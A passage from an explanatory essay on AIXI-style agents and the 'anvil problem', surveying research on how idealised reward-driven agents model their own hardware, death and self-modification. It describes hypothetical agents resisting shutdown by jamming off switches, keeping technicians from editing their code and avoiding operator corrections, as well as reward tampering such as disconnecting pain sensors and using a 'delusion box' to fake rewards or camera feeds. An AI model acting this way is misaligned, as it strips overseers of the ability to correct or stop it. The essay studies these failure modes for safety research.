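| Death, worth 0 | Refrains above 2.4% | Drops the anvil at any *p* |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | Refrains above 2.4% | Refrains above 2.4% |
| Ignorance, with normalisation | Drops the anvil at any *p* below 1 | Drops the anvil at any *p* below 1 |

Some evidence suggests that normalisation improves prediction. In their other 2025 paper, on failures of embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter show that Joint AIXI's forecasts can go wrong in a world where each percept copies the last action, if an adversary chooses the actions. After normalisation, the forecasts become accurate in every deterministic environment. But this theorem covers only histories that never end, in which any forecast of death must be wrong, so it doesn't help decide what the gap means for a machine that can break.

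The argument for pessimism rests partly on mathematical convenience. For suitable utility functions, a program can approach the pessimistic value from below, which is not generally possible under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative. Wyeth presents the paper as one line of evidence that might justify pessimism and says its implications need further study.

Wyeth and Hutter also generalise AIXI so that its designers can score whole histories directly, including ones that end. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference to the score. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, waiting one more step is always better.

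With this version, designers could choose the value of death. If they scored an immediate end at −250, the robot would not drop the anvil once *p* exceeded about 0.08%, so even the 10-bit rule would stop it. But the penalty would apply to every gap, whatever its cause. The robot would also turn down a harmless action with the same payoff if 0.1% of its weight were on programs that stopped producing output at that point.

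## The reply that AIXI would learn to protect its hardware

The workshop robot drops the anvil when its estimate of the risk, *p*, is below 2.4%, and ordinary work doesn't raise that estimate. Hutter doubts that this matters in practice. According to Cole Wyeth, his co-author on the two 2025 papers, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. For much of history, people believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine.

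In a comment on Bensinger's post, Wyeth argues that an agent with a camera can watch itself act, just as someone writing a note sees the words appear and the hand holding the pen. AIXI does not have to explain its own actions, but it must predict what the camera will show, and good predictions need a model of the arm, the cables and the cabinet. Wyeth allows that this model might leave out the part of the machine that produces and stores the actions, which is an important exception because the anvil crushes that part.

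Wyeth doesn't claim to speak for Hutter. In their joint paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter write that a general AI would presumably need to know that it exists inside its environment and that physical laws govern its computations. Hutter therefore seems to regard dualism as a tolerable flaw in AIXI.

### What pain does for people

One reader objected that people who believed in souls also felt pain, so they had a strong reason not to damage their bodies, whatever they thought would happen after death. The reader also argued that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin, because otherwise a convert could reach heaven by dying straight after baptism. On this view, the belief was harmless only because pain and the ban on suicide kept people alive.

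Wyeth replied that designers can give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward when its body is at risk, without having to explain to it what its body is. AIXI would receive these lower rewards long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid whatever caused them.

Another commenter thought that comparing AIXI with people held it to too high a standard. People who can't feel pain do things much like dropping an anvil on their heads. They poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on injured feet until they lose their legs to infection. The commenter argued that if people need pain to stay safe, it is unfair to demand that AIXI manage without it. Wyeth agreed that pain signals seem wise, but expected a sufficiently smart agent that cared only about its goal to avoid such injuries without them.

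The people in these examples presumably know that their eyes and feet are parts of them, so their injuries show that this knowledge is not enough to make someone careful. The injuries don't show that an agent without this knowledge would be just as safe once it had pain signals.

### Whether any learner could make the same mistake

Bensinger asked researchers who work on AIXI to comment on his posts, and published three replies anonymously. One argued that any learner, including a person, may not know that an anvil is deadly before trying it. The researcher said this has nothing to do with whether the learner understands its own algorithm, and that people don't understand theirs either. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* made a similar point about an AIXItl that can rewrite its own source code. The commenter argued that it would probably replace itself with something useless, but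 so would any agent that started without detailed information about its environment.

Parents make up for this ignorance in children, and one commenter on Bensinger's post wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' precautions. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs good data as well as a good design. But he distinguished between errors caused by missing data and errors caused by a biased starting point, and argued that AIXI's were the second kind. A child who has never seen an accident can learn from one that happens to somebody else. If AIXI's starting assumptions prevent it from applying that lesson to itself, more data may not help.

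The specialist denied that the assumptions have this effect. If the command for the left arm starts moving the right arm after step 718, AIXI will believe that it sent the left command and will see the right arm move. A world in which this happens is a computable environment, so AIXI can learn about it, as it can about any other computable change to what its commands do.

This reply assumes that AIXI's records still contain the command it chose. If the interference happens inside the processor, the records might contain the altered command, and AIXI would then have no mismatch to learn from. Wyeth's proposal deals with this case.

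### Training by reward and punishment

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia first suggests ordinary training, in which a person watches the robot and presses a button to punish dangerous behaviour. Bensinger answers that the punishment would come too late if the robot had just smashed itself with an anvil. Xia then proposes lowering the reward a little as soon as the robot starts to lift the anvil.

This would work in the workshop. Dropping the anvil earns the robot only 0.2 more than normal work, so a deduction slightly larger than 0.2 would stop it even if it were certain to survive. It could learn about the deduction from light knocks that do no damage. Other jobs are harder to make safe this way. Bensinger's example is a mountain-rescue robot, which has to work near cliffs, where one wrong movement can destroy it.

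He also points out that the robot would learn to predict what the trainer considers dangerous. If it expected the trainer to overlook an unusual hazard, it would expect no punishment for going near it.

Small punishments also fail to deter a robot that suspects a large reward lies beyond them. In the earlier experiment, the robot drops the anvil if it assigns a probability above 29% to the hypothesis that it will receive a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The trainer would have to deduct 2, twice the most the robot can earn in a step, to deter it regardless of how likely it finds the hypothesis. Bensinger suggests that the punishment might need to be about as large as all the reward the agent could hope for in future, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything the agent does. Heavy penalties are also risky because a robot that expected them to outweigh its rewards would prefer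 to die.

The robot would also notice the trainer's hand moving towards the button before each punishment. It would correctly conclude that it can approach the cliff unpunished when nobody is there. An automatic pain sensor avoids this problem, but the robot may want to disconnect it. If knocks during normal work reduce the robot's reward by an average of 0.1 per step, working with the sensor connected is worth 7. Spending one step disconnecting the sensor leaves 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot disconnects it.

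Xia also suggests tampering with the hardware in harmless ways. The trainers might hold a magnet near a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. After enough of these tests, AIXI would know which physical changes go with which changes in its behaviour. Bensinger replies that the tests won't teach it much about damage to its memory, since the damage may also erase the memory of the test.

### Two ways to continue after interference

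AIXI's definition specifies its behaviour only after histories that it could have produced itself. If an electrode in its processor forces a different action, the history becomes off-policy, and someone has to choose how AIXI acts afterwards. Wyeth found that he and Hutter had disagreed about the anvil partly because they had made this choice differently.

The usual answer is to apply AIXI's formula to the actions that actually occurred. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then being handed the controller. The friend's mistakes are evidence about the rules of the game only through their results on the screen. Under this definition, AIXI treats its own forced actions the same way, and plans as though it will have full control from now on, however often it has lost control before.

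Wyeth's alternative ignores the actions that occurred and works out what AIXI would have done. It starts with the action AIXI would choose before receiving any percept. It combines this with the first percept actually received and calculates AIXI's second choice, and so on up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here *a*\* stands for a recomputed action and *e* for a percept in the agent's memory. The new policy acts on the recomputed history, whatever actions *a* really took place:

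$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1})=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The two policies are the same as long as nothing interferes, but differ otherwise. Suppose the workshop robot can work at either of two benches. Bench A gives a reward of 1 for moving the arm left and 0 for moving it right, but a magnet near that bench reverses 30% of the robot's commands inside the processor. Bench B gives a reward of 0.8 per step and has no magnet. At bench A the robot always chooses left.

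| | Usual definition | Recomputed history |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot learns about bench A | Left always pays 1 | Left pays 1 only 70% of the time |
| Forecast for bench A | 10 | 7 |
| Forecast for bench B | 8 | 8 |
| Choice | Bench A | Bench B |
| Actual value of that choice | 7 | 8 |

Under the usual definition, the robot's records show that every left movement earned 1 and every right movement earned 0. It doesn't intend to move right, so it has no reason to expect more right movements. With the recomputed history, it finds that it chose left every time and often earned 0, so it learns that commands are unreliable at bench A.

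Wyeth thinks human memory may resemble the second definition. People observe their own actions when they hear the words they say or see their hands grasp things, but they may have no separate record of the decisions behind those actions, and may reconstruct the decisions afterwards. He calls this argument far from rigorous.

Wyeth also considers how the alternative might fail. The physics of the processor determines what the arm does whether or not anyone interferes, so AIXI might conclude that its choices have no effect. He expects this hypothesis to lose weight when nobody is interfering, because it has to predict AIXI's actions from physics, which is very difficult. A hypothesis that takes the recomputed actions as inputs has the exact actions without needing to predict them. AIXI would then treat its choices as effective in the conditions where they are.

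### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proves that, for this version of AIXI, interference with its actions is equivalent to living in a different world. Let *f* describe the interference. It gives the probability that action *a*′ takes place when the agent has chosen *a*, and it may depend on *h*′, the history of earlier percepts and executed actions. A policy π subject to this interference becomes

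$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid h'_t)=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid h'_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h'_t)$$

The same interference can instead form part of the environment. If μ is the original environment, the altered one takes the chosen actions as inputs and changes them before they have any effect:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid h'_i,a_i)$$

In terms of the video game, someone in another room hacks into the controller and changes some of the button presses. For the player, this is simply how the game behaves. The theorem states that, for every sequence of percepts,

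$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})=\mu_f^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability of these percepts when Wyeth's version acts in the original environment and something interferes with its actions. The right side is their probability when ordinary AIXI acts without interference in the altered environment. Since the percepts include the rewards, the two agents also have the same expected value:

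$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The proof relies on Wyeth's version choosing deterministically from the percepts alone. The sum over possible choices therefore has only one nonzero term, the one for the recomputed action. Summing over all the actions that might be executed then gives the definition of μ_f. At bench A, for example, the robot chooses left, the arm goes left 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 with probability 0.7. In the altered environment, the command "left" itself earns a reward of 1 with the same probability.

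Wyeth concludes that his version deals optimally with any computable interference, even a crushed processor, because *f* may ignore the chosen action and return "no movement" forever. This gives AIXI a way to learn about the programs with a switch, in which its actions stop having any effect once the anvil lands.

But "optimally" means only as well as AIXI would do in the altered world, and AIXI can do badly in particular worlds. The theorem also assumes that the agent's memory of its percepts is intact and that it recomputes its choices correctly, so it doesn't answer Bensinger's point about damaged memories. And whether AIXI drops an anvil depends on how likely it thinks the anvil is to cause permanent interference, which the theorem doesn't establish.

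### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth argues informally for that last step. Before engineers give the agent powerful limbs, they show it data about the outside world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. The agent learns that its commands fail when someone disturbs certain circuits. The best explanation combines the physics of the outside world with the physics of those circuits, which an agent that already has the physics of the outside world can describe briefly. The same physics implies that a falling anvil might stop its commands from ever working again. AIXI can therefore believe that the effects of its choices depend on its processor, although it still can't believe that the choices themselves do.

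The robot can therefore learn from harmless tampering that its own commands depend on a processor, which it could not learn from the wreck of an identical machine.

In the earlier example, a rule that made the anvil fatal took 10 extra bits, and *p* was about 0.1%. To lift *p* above 2.4%, training has to improve the odds by a factor of about 26 without showing the robot a fatal accident. It could do this by making a general explanation shorter than a list of exceptions. Suppose the robot needs 4 bits to describe each kind of tampering as a separate exception, and 30 bits for a model of the processor that accounts for them all and also implies that an anvil would be fatal. If these are the only hypotheses, the model has 1/65 of the weight after six kinds of tampering, so *p* is 1.5%. After a seventh, the list takes 28 bits and *p* rises to 20%. Repeating an old test would not help, because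 the list already covers it.

Another defender of AIXI relied on the same preference for short explanations, arguing that a rule against damaging one's body is shorter than a rule that forbids fire, lava, acid and sharks but recommends anvils.

The robot recovers from every one of these tests, though, so they fit a model in which its commands always start working again once whatever stopped them is gone. A robot with that model might expect to carry on after someone lifted the anvil off. It needs the data about the outside world to learn that crushed circuits don't recover.

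The Alignment Forum's entry on the anvil problem mentions the argument that redefining AIXI's off-policy behaviour may be enough in practice. Wyeth claims only a partial solution. His version learns about its hardware only from how interference affects its performance, and he suspects that it could not work out that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist. He also agreed with a reader that upgrades may be harder for it to understand than damage. He expects small variations on AIXI, including one that predicts its own choices, to succeed with some guidance early on, but accepts that the usual version might eventually destroy itself.

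### What the training needs

The engineers must find tests that disturb the processor without breaking it, and finish them before the robot can reach an anvil. They must also make sure the effects show up in the robot's percepts. If the magnet at bench A had reversed the arm without changing the robot's observations or rewards, the robot would have learnt nothing from the test.

The robot must also approximate AIXI well. Recomputing every past choice makes the calculation take about *t* times as long at step *t*. If the robot gets a faster processor, it may also calculate that it would have made better choices in the past, and mistake its old errors for interference. Wyeth suggests that some approximations might then seek more computing power to reduce the supposed interference, though he has not been able to prove it.

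Even with perfect training and unlimited computing power, someone must still choose AIXI's starting weights, or prior. The example gave the general model 30 bits, but that number depends on the reference language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct priors that stop AIXI from acting on what it could learn. One of these, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow a fixed computable policy for as long as it expects that policy to earn more than some small amount ε.

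The construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. While the agent follows the chosen policy, ν gives exactly the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent obeys, its percepts are equally likely under both parts, so it never gathers evidence against ν. Disobeying can benefit the agent only if ν is false, and ξ has only ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight. If values lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is therefore worth less than ε.

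Suppose the chosen policy is to work for 1,000 steps, drop an anvil on the processor and then go back to work. With ε at 0.01, the robot gives about 99% of its weight to a world that punishes disobedience forever. Refusing to drop the anvil is worth at most 0.1 in the units used so far, while dropping it is worth 8.2 × (1 − *p*). The robot therefore drops the anvil unless *p* is above roughly 98.8%, so training that raised *p* from 0.1% to 20% would not change its decision.

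Wyeth's version could make this dogma harder to correct. Under the usual definition, operators could hold the robot's arm still at step 1,001 by controlling its processor. The robot's records would then show a departure from the policy, ν would predict zero reward forever, and the next positive reward would refute ν. A robot that recomputes its history would instead conclude that it had chosen to drop the anvil and that the command had failed. It would not count as having disobeyed, so the reward would not refute ν.

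Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that ignores all rewards after a fixed number of steps. Every program in the new reference language starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All such strings have the same weight, so on average each action leads to the same percepts. Every policy is then optimal, and only the rule for breaking ties determines whether the robot drops the anvil. Computable versions of AIXI have similar problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any actions.

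These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the reference languages behind them should count as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to define a natural language. One proposal requires short programs to translate between the candidate language and a trusted one, but a dogmatic language can meet this requirement. With ε at 0.01, it needs only 7 bits to run programs written in the trusted language. Translation in the other direction needs a description of the policy, which can also be short. The proposal also does not specify how to choose the trusted language.

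A dogmatic prior could equally favour a policy of avoiding anvils, which would protect the robot without any training, so the theorem doesn't show that self-destruction is likely. It does show that AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee that training will work. The designers therefore have to choose the prior carefully.

The standard remedy for a bad prior is extra exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weights and acts on it for a while. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior will eventually try the anvil. Leike and Hutter criticize another exploring agent, BayesExp, for having to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The specialist who replied to Bensinger thought AIXI's limited curiosity made it easier to supervise than a teenager,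 and suggested that a pessimistic version might be easier still, though its operators would have to push it to do anything.

### Learning to fear the off switch

If training succeeds, it also weakens the argument that AIXI would be easy to switch off, because a robot that has learnt to expect permanent interference from an anvil has the same reason to expect it from an off switch. After seven kinds of tampering, *p* is 20%. If the robot applies that figure to the switch and is certain that someone will press it, it will jam the switch as well as avoid the anvil, since 20% is above the 11% threshold for jamming.

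With *p* between 2.4% and 11%, the robot would avoid the anvil and still leave the switch alone. The operators could not rely on keeping *p* in this range, because in the example the seventh test took it from below the range to above it. The range also depends on how much the robot loses by jamming the switch. If it could jam the switch while it worked and lose only 0.1, it would do so once *p* passed 1.4%. In that case, after six kinds of tampering, it would jam the switch and still drop the anvil.

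The switch differs from the anvil because the operators can turn the robot back on. If they switch it off every evening and on every morning, it may learn that normal work resumes after each shutdown and that no lasting harm is done. It would then have little reason to resist being switched off for the night. But a robot that understands its hardware could also work out what would happen if nobody switched it on again, and it would have a reason to resist once it saw signs that the operators were planning this.

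Pain signals are more selective. A sensor that lowers the reward when something hits the cabinet, but not when someone flips the switch, gives the robot a reason to avoid anvils without teaching it that its commands depend on the processor. The operators would have to accept the weaknesses that Bensinger described, and the robot might still learn about its processor in other ways.

An agent using Wyeth's version would also avoid temporary corrections. Orseau and Armstrong's method for safe interruption requires the agent's history to record forced actions as the agent's own choices, as the usual definition does. Suppose we replace the magnet at bench A with an operator who overrides 30% of the robot's commands to correct its work. Under the usual definition, the robot stays at the bench and expects no more corrections. With the recomputed history, it learns that it loses control of its arm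 there and moves to the bench where nobody corrects it.

The same reasoning applies to a technician who plans to edit the robot's program. This version of AIXI treats the edit as interference that will replace its chosen actions with others. If it has learned from earlier edits to expect this, it will act to keep the technician out.

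## Whether self-preservation returns when the agent is part of its world

Harmless tampering might teach AIXI that its commands depend on a processor, but its formula would still treat the agent's choices as coming from outside the world. Some researchers have instead changed the formula by putting the agent's code inside the environment, which gives a different agent. One contributor to *Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out that connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code produces a formalism that is no longer AIXItl.

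Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents of this kind in a series of papers in 2011 and 2012. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they argue that such an agent, if driven by reward, would in reasonable circumstances behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can.

### Code that the world can rewrite

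In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code is text in the environment. At every step, an external computer of unlimited speed runs the code and produces an action, which includes a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment then returns a percept and the code that will run next, which may be the old code, the proposed code or something else.

This changes the value formula in one important place. Without the weights on later steps, it reads

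$$V(ha)=\sum_{e,c}\rho(e,c\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(h')+V(h'\,c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

Here ρ is the agent's belief about its environment, *c* is the code that the environment returns, and *h*′ is the history after adding the action, the percept and the new code. In AIXI's formula, the best action follows every history, but in this one the next action is *c*(*h*′), the output of the new code.

The agent still evaluates the future with its current utility function, so it is a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues later concluded that only realistic agents can modify themselves safely.

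If the workshop robot used this formula and expected the anvil to leave it with blank code and no further reward, it would not drop the anvil. It would also keep out a technician whose edit would stop it working. Here too, death and a change of goals are both replacements of the agent's code. Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if its code can change so that it no longer optimises its utility function.

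They trace this idea to their companion paper of the same year, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, in which agents could rewrite themselves and so could ruin themselves. They describe the environment in that paper as able to read the agent's code but not change it, whereas in their 2012 paper it can do both. This matters for the off switch because an environment that can only read the code can reward or punish the agent based on it, but cannot replace that code.

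### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau also give their agents a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which the box uses to alter the next percept before the agent receives it. At first the box changes nothing. The box stands for any shortcut a real machine might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

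They compare four agents, which differ in what they score and how they weight later steps.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-driven | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable stream |
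| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau show that the reward-driven agent will use the box once the probability that it exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward the agent would expect without using it. With *r* at 0.8, this is about 83%. The bound is conservative because it assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that an agent in a world without a box could earn the maximum by not trying. The workshop robot would risk only one step of work, so it would try the box at a probability of about 29%, the same threshold as for its experiment with the anvil.

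A goal-seeking robot told to fill a tray with sorted bolts could write a picture of a full tray into its own camera feed. This would satisfy the goal because the goal is defined by observations. Since the robot also prefers to reach its goal sooner, it has an incentive to fake the feed whenever the shortest convincing series of observations takes less time than actually filling the tray.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it already knows what the box will show. It may learn that the box exists, but it has to look at the world outside to find out which of the many worlds with a box it lives in.

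In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser likens the reward-driven agent to rats that could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. Ring and Orseau compare the agent's behaviour to human drug use, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It also keeps receiving information about the world, because it only needs to falsify the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations too, so they lose that information.

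### How the reward-driven agent becomes a survival agent

With unlimited reward from the box, the agent can lose only by losing control of the box. To make this precise, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step on which its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They then compare it with the reward-driven agent under these conditions:

- The environment can leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action, asks to remain a simpleton and makes the box output 0.
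- The agent can falsify its reward and still receive true information about the world, including the true reward.
- Both agents already know their environment and look equally far ahead.

While its original code is intact, the best reward-driven agent sets the box to 1 at every step, so it always receives a reward of 1. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. The two agents give every future the same score, so they choose the same actions.

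Until now, the workshop robot has jammed the off switch only if it thought a press was more than about 11% likely, because jamming used up a step of work. In Ring and Orseau's model, each action has one part for the box and another for the world, so the robot can collect a reward of 1 from the box while its arm jams the switch. It no longer loses a step of work by jamming, so any chance of a press is enough to make it jam the switch.

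The robot now protects its code, including its utility function, but has stopped sorting bolts. This kind of goal preservation doesn't help the designers, who used reward only to get the bolts sorted. The robot would also be harder to correct, because it would treat an attempt to take away the box as a threat to its reward.

The two agents behave exactly alike only under certain conditions. Suppose the environment could also replace the robot's code with a faster version that sets the box to 1 as well. The survival agent would refuse the upgrade because its code would no longer be the original. The reward-driven agent would lose nothing and might accept. It protects whatever keeps its reward high, and that means protecting its original code only when the alternative is a simpleton.

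The result also depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If the box kept its last program when the agent stopped sending new ones, the reward would stay at 1 after the robot lost its code. The robot would foresee this loss and have no reason to prevent it.

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that the equivalence will eventually hold for an agent that has to learn about its environment, but they don't prove it. They also argue that a survival agent can learn to be too cautious. In their example, whenever the agent takes action 0, the world deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking action 0 for good, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

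Such an agent would dislike even a short shutdown that did no lasting harm, because it scores 0 for every step it spends switched off.

### The other agents and the threat of death

The prediction-seeking agent also comes to resemble the survival agent if losing its code would expose it to a complicated world that it can't predict. But unlike the reward-driven agent, it faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". To live longer, it needs information about dangers, but to get that information it has to observe the world and make prediction errors.

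The goal-seeking agent's behavior depends on its goal. The agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its goal in the real world and use the box only if that pursuit looked too dangerous.

Ring and Orseau favour the knowledge-seeking agent as a basis for general AI because it stays interested in the real world. They argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent, since an agent must survive to learn but can survive without learning. To keep choosing its actions intelligently, however, it must stop the world from modifying it. An operator who wanted to switch it off would face resistance for a different reason, and the agent might explore parts of the workshop the operator wanted left alone.

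### An agent that the world computes

The external computer in the 2011 model is a remnant of dualism, because nothing in the world can slow it down or break it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes it in two stages. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent which doesn't recognise that an outside source might alter its computer or memory "may tend toward highly risky behaviors", which is the anvil objection in general form.

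A space-embedded agent keeps both its code and its memory in the environment, but an outside computer runs the code. The agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the policy it gets. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will update its code or give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI and AIXItl cannot make these predictions even in principle. Neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself.

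A space-time-embedded agent also runs on a computer that is part of the environment. The definition becomes very short:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>*t*</sub> is the content of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, ρ predicts how it develops, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight given to that step. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, but this one takes a single maximum, over initial programs π<sub>1</sub> for the agent up to a given length. After that, the world computes everything, including what the agent does. Orseau and Ring therefore say that only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that they too are part of the environment.

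In this framework, the agent avoids the anvil only if the best-scoring initial program makes it do so. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, as in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a pattern inside the square is its "heart". The utility function is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program makes the agent avoid them, perhaps by sophisticated means.

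The utility function in the heart example rewards survival directly, so the example doesn't show that embedding alone produces self-preservation. Orseau and Ring mention another utility function, which counts the live cells in the whole environment. The best program for that function might sacrifice the original agent if this filled the grid with live cells. They present their framework as a way to ask what it means for an agent to live and die, and point out that the answer depends on the boundary between the agent and its environment.

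Another of Orseau and Ring's examples shows why an agent that understands its own code might want to replace it. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. They use this to show that no reward-driven agent can do as well as all others in every environment. An agent that knew it was in such an environment would have a strong reason to replace its code, since almost any change would raise its reward from 0 to 1.

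Full embedding also brings technical difficulties. Wyeth and Hutter think the most extreme version captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only after proving something about their successors. Reasoning that is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may lead the agent to approve obviously bad changes, while reasoning that is too weak prevents it from approving obviously good ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, mentions one form of faulty reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever.

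### Worlds that contain agents as powerful as AIXI

Later researchers made smaller changes to AIXI. One line of work deals with its incomputability, which keeps AIXI itself and other AIXI agents out of its hypotheses. An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. If every hypothesis could consult a strong enough oracle, AIXI could be among its own hypotheses, but the agent reasoning about them would then normally need an even stronger oracle.

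In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it has more than a 50% chance of printing 1, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so there is no contradiction.

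Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are worlds that can consult such an oracle, so they can contain other reflective AIXI agents. The workshop robot could then have an exact model of an identical robot beside it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

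Reflective AIXI offers only limited help with the anvil problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies it as decoupled, meaning that it treats its own policy as separate from the world. The agent still supplies its actions from outside and plans as though it will always choose the best ones. According to both papers, the construction solves problems of prediction among agents, but neither paper reports a result from it about death, shutdown or a change of goals.

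### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI addresses the assumption about future choices more directly. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and updates the weights by watching its own actions. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

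where *Q* is the value of taking action *a* now and letting the mixture ζ choose every later action in the mixture of environments ξ. Self-AIXI optimises only the present step. For later steps, it relies on a prediction of what it will do, and the prediction can be that it will act badly.

This would let the workshop robot represent the loss of its processor. One policy in ζ might be "work until the anvil falls, then never move again". If that policy has a weight of *p* and the others predict normal work, the robot won't drop the anvil once *p* exceeds about 2.8%, the same threshold as for a forecast of zeros. But if the policy takes 10 bits more to describe than plain "work", *p* again starts at about 0.1%, far too low to stop the robot.

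Tampering might lead Self-AIXI to protect itself. At bench A, a magnet reverses 30% of the robot's commands inside the processor. If the records contain the actions the arm performed, Self-AIXI would see itself moving right 30% of the time and predict that this will continue. Choosing bench A permanently would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, against 8 for bench B, so the robot would choose bench B. AIXI, on the usual off-policy definition, would stay at bench A. This fits Wyeth's guess that an AIXI that predicts its own choices could learn about its hardware with some early guidance.

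Catt and colleagues do not consider interference of this kind. Their main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it gains experience. The theorem requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers. It also requires a condition on histories the agent would not produce itself, and Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this condition holds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that reflective oracles can satisfy the requirement about the policy class. In small experiments, Catt and colleagues' approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

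An agent that performs as well as AIXI need not be more careful about anvils than AIXI is. Catt and colleagues mention death only to note that agents meeting certain stronger standards of optimality are sure to die, and they derive nothing about shutdown or a change of goals. They suggest that a separate self-model makes the agent easier to inspect. Operators could look at what the agent predicts it will do after someone presses the switch.

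The separation also has a drawback. Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the world, so if it sees an anvil destroy an identical robot, it updates its model of the world but learns nothing about its own future actions.

### One model for the agent and its world

An agent that models its actions and percepts together could apply that lesson to itself. Joint AIXI, from Wyeth and Hutter, uses a universal mixture of programs that print the whole history, including the agent's own actions. A program that simulates the workshop can use the same routine for both robots and predict that an anvil would stop either one.

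Such a mixture can fail to learn even that each percept copies the last action, if an adversary chooses an uncomputable sequence of actions. Having to predict the actions as well as the percepts interferes with learning this simple rule. Normalisation fixes the problem in deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter think the fix is unlikely to extend to worlds that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

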